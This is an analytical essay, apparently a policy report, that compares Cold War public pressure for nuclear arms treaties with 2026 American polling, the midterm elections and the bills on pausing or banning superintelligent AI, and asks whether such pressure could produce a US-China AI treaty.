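Trump and Xi have a better personal relationship than most Cold War leaders had. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An arrangement that depends on the two men staying in power is weak, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and the MIRI draft would need to last for decades. A successor can easily drop a commitment, as Trump did when he left the Iran deal in 2018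 and let the Geneva dialogue lapse in 2025.

Trump has a better chance than most presidents of getting an agreement with China through the Senate, because many Republican senators would follow him. So far he has shown interest only in mild limits. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Xi doesn't face competitive elections and has more power over his country's companies than Trump has over American ones, which makes Xi's promises easier to carry out but harder for outsiders to check.

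Vaynman's theory suggests also considering how American politics looks from Beijing. In November 2026 the Republicans lost ground in midterm elections, as they had in 1986, when Gorbachev's advisers began to wonder whether Reagan might change course. Beijing doesn't seem to think Trump might do the same. Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the result had not altered Trump's basic approach to China. Global Times is a state newspaper and would be unlikely to print doubts about Trump on the day of a summit, so Chinese officials may be less certain in private.

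Nothing as large as Gorbachev's rise has shaken the American belief that China would cheat. Even if something did, Washington would be on Vaynman's risking path, where a government signs only with intensive monitoring. The inspection tools for AI data centres are still mostly prototypes, so if politics allowed a treaty in the next year or two, the means to verify it might not be ready.

### Other governments at the UN

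Limits have more support among countries that do not lead in AI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a release from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, lists events from the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led 22 countries in adopting a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council that testing models would need common standards.

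Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November he repeated that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

China publicly takes the opposite position. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, said the UN should be the main channel, with the American dialogue alongside it. Beijing gives up little by taking this position while Washington blocks any UN scheme, and the position appeals to countries that have no frontier AI companies. China has also founded a rival venue, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

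The 22 countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, and their declaration repeats a principle that Xi and Bessent already endorse. But it was a small state, Ireland, that first called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the General Assembly backed the idea unanimously in 1961. Nothing binding followed until the United States and the Soviet Union decided that a treaty suited them, and in August 1967 they put forward identical drafts. States without the bomb then used the negotiations to win promises that they would have access to civilian nuclear technology and that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Governments that drafted an AI treaty now could have the same influence later, if Washington and Beijing ever wanted one quickly.

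## What public pressure did for nuclear treaties

Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons put pressure on the nuclear powers from outside. Citizens of democracies could also press their own governments, and twice they did so on a scale that worried American presidents. From 1957 to 1963 they campaigned against nuclear tests, and from 1980 to 1984 for a freeze on the American and Soviet arsenals. A treaty followed each campaign, but it is harder to show that the campaigns caused the treaties, because the military balance and the leadership in Moscow were also changing.

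### Fallout, milk teeth and the test ban

Open-air nuclear tests scatter radioactive particles around the world, including strontium-90, which behaves like calcium in the body. In the 1950s it fell on pastures, passed into cows' milk, and built up in the bones and teeth of children who drank the milk. This gave even parents who had not thought much about nuclear weapons a reason to object to the tests.

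In December 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting milk teeth to measure the strontium in them, and they eventually received about 300,000. In 1963 they announced that children's uptake of strontium had risen thirty-fold since 1951, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The physician Eric Reiss presented the results to the Senate when he testified for the test ban, according to *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

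Some later accounts give the survey too much credit. One well-known result is that St Louis children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. This can't have influenced a treaty signed in 1963, because the teeth of the children born that year had not yet grown. The survey also started collecting teeth after President Eisenhower's suspension of tests began in the autumn of 1958, although the Missouri Encyclopedia says it probably helped persuade him to suspend them.

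The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* says that President Kennedy cited the survey's findings when he signed the treaty. In a July 1963 speech quoted in PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", but he did not mention a study in that line. PeaceVoice also says he was already seeking a ban. The survey probably gave better evidence to a campaign that was already well under way.

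The best-known group in that campaign was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. It introduced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement that called on all countries to stop testing immediately. The magazine editor Norman Cousins wrote the advertisement, and 48 prominent Americans signed it. Women Strike for Peace began four years later, when tens of thousands of women left their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered signatures against testing from thousands of scientists.

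Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling the main credit for pushing the president toward the treaty, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. Wiesner was close to the decision, but he was recalling it years later.

In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) finds that protest at home and abroad convinced the Eisenhower administration that any arms control talks would have to put testing first. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as Atoms for Peace. Knopf also finds that protesters had little influence on the terms once negotiations were under way.

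Public opinion did not always favour a test ban. In July 1961, a Gallup poll found that Americans favoured resuming tests by about two to one. Kennedy's advisers also pressed him to resume, fearing that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing at the end of August, and the United States soon followed.

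After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He met Khrushchev for more than three hours in December 1962 and for six hours the next April, when the talks had stalled over the number of inspections. Khrushchev thought Kennedy had gone back on an offer, and Cousins persuaded him that it was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to offer Moscow a fresh start and drafted material for the speech Kennedy gave at American University on 10 June 1963. Negotiators agreed on the treaty less than seven weeks later.

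In *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, the historian Lawrence Wittner calls the speech the catalyst. Cousins got some of his access through his magazine and through Pope John XXIII, who had asked him to see Khrushchev on another matter. Wittner argues that leading a large movement made Cousins more influential.

To get the treaty through the Senate, Kennedy created public pressure as well as responding to it. He set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely ran, and Cousins debated Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known opponent, on television. By September about 80% of Americans supported the treaty. Kennedy also promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that underground testing would continue vigorously.

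The treaty then weakened the movement that had helped produce it. Testing went underground, where it released far less fallout. According to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, many people concluded that the nuclear danger had passed, while activists turned their attention to the Vietnam War. SANE had wanted the test ban to be a first step toward disarmament, but most of the ban's wider support seems to have come from people worried about fallout.

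### The freeze campaign

In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking for an American halt, and she told them that most Americans would support a halt by both countries.

Local votes soon suggested that she was right. In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* notes that it won in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. In WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, one organiser valued the ballot questions as a way to teach people about the arms race, using methods that ranged from house meetings to television advertisements.

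On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in the country until then. That autumn ten states voted on a nuclear freeze, and nine approved it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico counts about 18 million votes, 60% in favour. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* cites five polls from 1983 in which an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

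People cared less about the freeze than these numbers suggest. Ranney (1983) calculated an average turnout of 37.6% on the freeze measures, compared with 40.2% for all referendums that year. Maar cites a Newsweek poll from March 1982 in which 60% favoured a freeze but 43% had not heard of the campaign.

The campaign benefited in Congress because Reagan had not yet proposed anything on long-range weapons and freeze supporters offered their own proposals, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for an immediate freeze. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner responded with a resolution for a freeze at equal and much lower levels, which Reagan could support because it would come only after a deal on reductions.

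The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding version of the immediate freeze in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate defeated the freeze, and Reagan won re-election easily in 1984. Maar argues that politicians used the campaign's popularity to win elections while watering down its proposal.

The White House took the freeze movement seriously. In an April 1982 memo that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library, an aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the freeze could crowd out every public issue except jobs. Another aide, James Cicconi, recommended adopting the word "freeze" to win over some of the movement's supporters. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, organised officials to speak against the freeze around the country. He told Wittner that he had worried about the movement's effect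 on the new weapons programmes in Congress and on the 1984 election.

Most of these memos are about how to beat the movement, but Knopf identifies a change in policy. The administration had planned to modernise its nuclear forces before it negotiated. Under pressure from the freeze campaign, it agreed to talks earlier and hurried to prepare its own proposals. The talks on long-range weapons that eventually led to START I opened in June 1982.

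### Protest, missiles and Gorbachev

Europe had its own peace movement. In 1979, in response to new Soviet SS-20 missiles, NATO decided to place 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 and to offer Moscow talks in the meantime. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the plan in cities such as Bonn and London. Until the end of 1981 the White House seemed to worry more about these protests than about American ones, according to *The SDI*, a study of the American anti-nuclear movement.

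In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The idea had come up earlier in the West German debate. Maar reports that most observers thought Washington expected Moscow to refuse, and Moscow did refuse. In October 1983 more than two million people demonstrated across Western Europe, but the American missiles began to arrive the next month and Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which adopted the zero option and extended it to shorter-range missiles.

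Wittner gives the movements much of the credit. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Wittner also calls Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, a convert to the movement. Gorbachev often met Western activists, and in 1988 he said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations.

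Christopher Ford (2025) argues in *Struggling with The Bomb* that the INF Treaty happened despite the protesters, who wanted NATO to cancel its missiles. If NATO had done so, he says, Moscow would have had no reason to give up the SS-20s. He thinks the two sides could agree because the United States had caught up, the Soviet Union saw that more competition was futile, and Gorbachev's reforms had eased tensions.

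Ford, a former American arms control official, also points out that protest puts pressure only on governments that face voters. In 1978 President Carter put off production of the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill with radiation, after a campaign that the Soviet Union had secretly encouraged, and the Soviets gave up nothing in return.

Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, puts more weight on the two leaders. A hawk, who favours confrontation, can convince voters that peace with a rival is safe. A dove, who favours compromise, has more trouble persuading voters but negotiates more eagerly. Gorbachev faced no elections, so he could act on his wish for cooperation, while Reagan's long anti-communist record protected him at home. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. He studied only these two successes, so we can't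 tell how often such pairs fail.

Knopf's claim is narrower than Wittner's. In a book published in 1998 he described three routes from protest to policy:

1. Politicians fear losing votes at the next election.
2. Protesters join forces with members of Congress and other insiders who already share some of their goals.
3. Officials use the protesters' ideas in arguments inside the government.

Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, tested the claim statistically over the Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on long-range weapons. The test measured willingness to negotiate, not whether the talks produced a signed treaty.

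Knopf's main finding is about how negotiations began, while much of Ford's criticism is about how they ended. Ford says Reagan held out until the United States had caught up, but talks on missiles in Europe opened two years before the first American ones arrived, and talks on long-range weapons opened four years before the MX missile entered service. Those dates support Knopf. However, the INF Treaty came after the deployment that the protesters had tried to stop, which supports Ford.

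Neither protest nor missiles explain why the Soviet position changed. Yuri Andropov broke off the talks when he faced the American missiles in 1983, but Gorbachev faced more of them and agreed to destroy 1,846 Soviet missiles in exchange for 846 American ones. The timing also weakens Wittner's account, since the freeze campaign was in decline when Gorbachev made his main concessions. The 1988 interview came after the treaty, when Gorbachev had nothing to lose by praising Western activists.

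A comparison of four episodes makes it easier to separate the explanations:

| Episode | Western protest | American view of the balance | Soviet leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1958–63 | Strong | Well ahead | Khrushchev, who wanted a ban | Treaty |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1967–72 | Weak at first, then strong against missile defences | Losing its lead | Brezhnev, willing after some delay | Two agreements |
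| Freeze and European missiles, 1981–84 | Very strong | Reagan thought it was behind | Brezhnev, then Andropov and Chernenko | Talks that broke down |
| INF, 1985–87 | Declining | Gap closed | Gorbachev | Treaty |

Protest was strongest in the one episode that produced no treaty. There was hardly any protest when President Johnson first proposed the SALT talks, as Knopf himself acknowledged. The test ban showed that equality between the two sides wasn't necessary either. The only thing all three successes share is a Soviet leader who wanted a deal. Four episodes are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the view that protest can get a government to negotiate but can't make the other side agree.

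Better evidence would come from records of the decisions. Minutes from early 1982 might show whether American officials brought the START talks forward because of the freeze campaign, pressure from allies or their own schedule. Soviet records could show what Gorbachev told his colleagues in private about Western protest, the American missiles and the Soviet economy. Historians could also compare NATO governments. The Netherlands, for example, had a very strong peace movement and delayed its decision to accept missiles until 1985. If governments like the Dutch one pressed Washington harder for a deal than those facing weaker protest, the case for public influence would be stronger.

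### Why hawks find ratification easier

Public support can also help after a treaty is signed, but the Senate pays close attention to who signed it. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz use a mathematical model and four case studies to explain why. A president knows more than most senators about whether a rival will keep its word. A dovish president might want to cut weapons whatever the rival does, so senators learn little about the rival from that president's signature.

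In the model, politician $i$ values a given level of armament at

$$U_i=(1-m_D)+g_i\,\frac{m_D}{m_D+m_F}$$

where $m_D$ and $m_F$ are the shares of their resources that the home country and its rival spend on arms. The first term is what the home country has left for everything else. The second is its influence over the rival, and $g_i$ is how much the politician cares about that influence, so hawks have a higher $g_i$.

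Suppose a treaty would cut the home country's share from 15% to 10% and the rival's from 10% to 5%. With invented values of $g_i$, the results are:

| President | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove ($g=0.4$) | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Hawk ($g=0.9$) | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

A hawkish leader gains from signing a treaty only if the rival complies, so senators can take that leader's signature as a sign that the deal is safe. A dovish leader gains even if the rival cheats, and so needs someone else to vouch for the deal, usually a hawkish senator who knows the subject.

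That senator can ask for something in return for an endorsement. Kreps and colleagues call this concession a "ratification premium", and it is usually more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is still informative even when everyone knows the president made a concession to get it, because the senator would demand more to support a bad treaty.

They compared two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president:

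| Treaty | President | What the president offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | A new submarine and bomber, which he wanted anyway | Approved 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | A rise of about 4% in defence spending, after Senator Sam Nunn asked for 4–5% | Withdrawn after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Almost nothing | Approved unanimously |
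| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | Approved 71–26 |

The pairs aren't perfectly matched. Relations with Moscow were worse in both Democratic cases, which would have raised doubts about any president's treaty. Some Republicans may also have simply wanted to deny Obama a success, and Kreps and colleagues concede that such partisanship looks the same as hawkishness in their model. Still, Carter came close to winning over Nunn before the invasion, so doves can get treaties approved if they offer enough in return.

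In this account, voters had little influence. Just before the Senate vote on New START, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% told the Pew Research Center that they had heard little or nothing about it. Those who wanted fewer nuclear weapons got the treaty, but it came with a large programme to build new ones.

### Popular treaties without the necessary votes

The comprehensive test ban was even more popular. A 1999 poll found 82% of Americans in favour, yet that October the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, well short of the 67 needed for approval. Republican leaders had held the treaty back for two years and then scheduled the vote at short notice. Only 7% of voting Republicans supported it, and even Richard Lugar, one of the party's strongest advocates of arms control, voted against it.

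Few voters had a pressing reason to complain. The United States had tested only underground since 1963 and not at all since 1992, so its tests were no longer putting strontium in milk. President Clinton, a Democrat, had also failed to find the kind of hawkish endorser that Kreps and colleagues describe, and supporters tried to organise only days before the vote.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted at the UN in 2017, had the opposite problem. It had the votes, but all nine nuclear-armed states have refused to sign it, as Wittner notes in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*. The treaty bans nuclear weapons outright and took effect in 2021, but most of its members had already given up the right to them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

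Knopf explains that supporters of the ban treaty expected this. They hoped a ban would gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, as earlier campaigns had done with landmines and cluster munitions. He thinks the meetings they held beforehand, where diplomats learned what a nuclear war would do, may have reduced the danger more than the treaty did, at least in the short run, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. Ford objects that the campaign can shame only democracies, so Russia and China would still have their weapons if it ever succeeded.

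### When public pressure helped

The successes and failures suggest five conditions under which public pressure is more likely to help produce a treaty:

1. People can see a harm to themselves or their children. Strontium-90 in milk gave the campaign against testing this advantage, and the comprehensive ban lacked it in 1999.
2. The demand is simple. Voters could understand a freeze on both arsenals without knowing one missile from another, although its simplicity also made it easy for Jackson and Warner to offer a freeze of their own.
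3. The movement has allies among officials and legislators. In 1963 the test ban had Wiesner in the White House and, in the Senate, Jackson, whose support reassured other hawks.
4. Negotiators have a proposal ready. The zero option was just over six years old when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty.
5. The rival is willing. Huge crowds in 1982 and 1983 could not get a treaty out of Andropov, and Gorbachev signed one after most of them had gone home.

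## Whether public pressure could bring about an AI treaty

Slowing AI is about as popular in the United States now as the nuclear freeze was in 1983, when polls found an average of 72% in favour. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults published on 30 September, found that 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. Another 14% favoured the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

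Polls made the nuclear freeze movement look stronger than it was, because many supporters cared little about the issue. Whether public opinion could lead to a treaty on AI depends on the same things as it did for nuclear arms control: a harm that people can see, a simple demand, allies in government, a proposal ready for negotiators, and a rival willing to agree.

### How the question changes the answer

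Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the share varies little with the wording of the question. An Associated Press-NORC poll found 64% in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in a February survey that also let people answer "not sure". YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May.

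Support for stopping AI development varies far more. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) contains the clearest test. The institute, which advocates caution, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The ban easily beat no regulation but lost badly to mandatory safety standards.

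Two other surveys asked about a pause in AI development. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which also campaigns for controls, asked 2,000 American adults whether they supported an immediate pause. In September 2026, a poll for Politico asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) to choose between a pause and continued development for its benefits. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the Politico results.

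| Survey | Choice offered | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose a pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Irtafax, September 2026 | A pause or further development | 45% to 51%, depending on the country |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, keep the pace or speed up | 30% |
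| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

Many people who prefer a halt to doing nothing would evidently accept a weaker measure. A government could therefore easily weaken a campaign for a halt by offering safety standards instead, much as Senators Jackson and Warner countered the nuclear freeze with a milder version.

Questions about superintelligence have a similar problem. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, but that figure is probably too high because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a study in which just over half of American voters opposed companies building such systems. As early as September 2023, 63%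 of voters in a YouGov poll said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

Pollsters have asked less about international agreements. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of coordinating standards with America's allies and 26% against, but a treaty most needs China, which the question did not cover. An earlier poll by the institute, from June 2024, came closer to asking about a treaty. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

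On competition with China, Americans give answers that seem to conflict:

- In December 2025, 80% of 1,001 voters preferred careful development and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*).
- In April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead (Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).
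- In September most of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.
- The same month, 81% told Quinnipiac that safety should come before staying ahead, and 69% said competing with China was important.

A limit on both countries would satisfy most of these wishes, and Randall Forsberg's nuclear freeze appealed to people for the same reason. A useful poll would ask people to choose between safety standards and a halt that China also accepts and inspectors can check.

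None of these surveys covers the Chinese public.

### What people can see

Parents in the 1950s could imagine strontium in their children's teeth, but losing control of an AI system is harder to picture, and people rate it below more familiar dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for the hacking of secure computers. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Fear of misuse can support an agreement to keep models from terrorists, but such an agreement doesn't require either country to stop training.

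A third is still a large share for a danger that has not yet hurt anybody. Europeans and Canadians seem to feel much the same. In the Politico poll, 55% to 65% of them, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Data centres are the part of the AI industry that people can see. On 3 November voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures about them and chose limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

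In these votes, people in Ohio and Illinois were deciding what could be built nearby, unlike the western Massachusetts town ballots that launched the nuclear freeze, in which voters took a position on national weapons policy. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, argues that utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure drove the Ohio and Illinois votes, and that treating them as support for a superintelligence ban misrepresents both.

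One result from the AI Policy Institute complicates that argument. In its survey, 57% of respondents wanted to ban a local data centre if the alternative was to build it with no rules on AI, but only 38% did if the alternative included rules on safety, security, transparency and retraining for workers. None of those rules would lower electricity bills, so part of the opposition seems to be about AI itself.

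The measures would do little to limit training. Many apply only to sites above 25 megawatts, and a site just under that threshold could hold well over 10,000 H100s, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two or three days. Developers can also build in another state. If they paid for their own power and moved away from towns, the opposition might fade while training continued, much as protest against nuclear tests faded once the tests went underground.

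Unlike strontium fallout, which benefited nobody, AI is also something people use. Although 57% in the ABC poll called AI bad for society, 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad for them. These personal benefits should be less of an obstacle to a halt on new models than to a ban on AI, since people could keep the models they have. Campaigners would have to explain that difference, and opponents would talk about the medical discoveries that a halt might delay.

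The evidence is weakest on how much voters care. An NBC exit poll found that 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. But about nine in ten said the same of the cost of living and of government corruption, and when voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). The poll question also combined AI with data centres, so it is unclear how many voters were thinking about superintelligence.

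### Who is asking for a halt, and in what words

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people with very different politics, such as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

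That demand is as easy to understand as the freeze, and it has since become a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. Eight days later, he and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposal, which Roll Call covered in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban superintelligence. Until the department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that took 10^25 operations or more, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

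Calls for a pause grew louder after the midterms. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor of the bill, asked her party to put a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". On 21 November protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London. The next day Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in an essay that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Ansari replied that action "can't wait until 2027", and Sanders called for a pause, a superintelligence ban and a national moratorium on data centres, according to Common Dreams.

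These demands differ in ways that matter for a treaty. A pause is temporary, while a ban would last until Congress repealed it. A data-centre moratorium affects AI that serves customers as well as AI in training. None of them mentions China, whereas Forsberg's nuclear freeze was a single demand that named both the United States and the Soviet Union.

Street protests over AI have also been small so far. No known AI march has drawn anything close to the million people who rallied for nuclear disarmament in New York in June 1982.

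Warnings from inside the industry have probably moved politicians more. *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) reports that a researcher leaving Anthropic wrote in September that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI soon promised to slow down. Dozens of members of Congress were promoting AI bills that month. A policy adviser quoted in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times) said most politicians had never before heard from a researcher.

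Unlike the weapons scientists who warned about the bomb, AI companies own the technology they are warning about, which makes their warnings more striking but also easier to doubt. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The statistician William Fithian, who proposed the ten-year pause built into chips, criticized Wang for asking the industry to act differently without saying that Meta would stop or that government should make it stop. If companies define restraint, they are likely to choose pacing rules they find acceptable, and the polls suggest that those rules would satisfy much of the public.

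### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and several of the winners had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Candidates who supported a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. But Trump's approval rating of about 38% and voters' unhappiness about prices also contributed to the results. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warned against attributing the results directly to data centres, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

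Two networks of political groups spent money specifically on AI:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic and AI safety donors |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

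These figures come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The success rates aren't comparable, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest victory came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

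That victory drew protests from OpenAI employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. The two networks then largely avoided close races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis of federal records from late October, which found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In Florida, Byron Donalds won the governorship with over $2 million of advertising from the industry network, then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

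Public opinion therefore made it riskier for politicians to side openly with the industry, but it did not produce a well-funded campaign for a halt. Half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and Anthropic's chief executive opposes a pause.

No bill has passed, and the Sanders–Casar bill is in committee in both chambers. Ordinary legislation usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, but a treaty needs 67 and would therefore require many Republicans. The history of ratification suggests that a hawk's endorsement would help. Senator Ted Cruz has said that strict rules could make the United States lose its lead, but in September he called AI "scary stuff" on television and supported work with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic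 risks. Three Republicans signed a letter that month asking House leaders for urgent legislation, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. A treaty would need support from Republicans like these, but neither Cruz nor the signatories have endorsed limits that would bind both countries.

The president decides whether to negotiate, and Trump has not changed his position. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, about two weeks after his party's defeat, he called AI "almost completely good" while conceding "some bad elements", according to VOA. Protest influenced earlier presidents partly by making them fear the next election. Reagan had to face voters in 1984, but Trump cannot run again, so that pressure now falls mainly on the Republicans who want to succeed him.

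### Whether pressure would restrain only one side

The measures with the most public support in the United States would restrain only the United States. Limits on American data centres would not affect Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when an American department was ready, regardless of what China was doing. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after about six months of an American pause. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, already uses this argument against much milder rules, and many voters may find it persuasive. In June, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was (Pew Research Center, 2026).

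Carter got nothing in return for delaying the neutron bomb, which supports the worry. Supporters of a pause can point to the test ban, which also began with much stronger protest in the West than in the Soviet Union and ended with a treaty that bound both. Khrushchev wanted a ban for his own reasons and didn't need a Soviet movement to push him.

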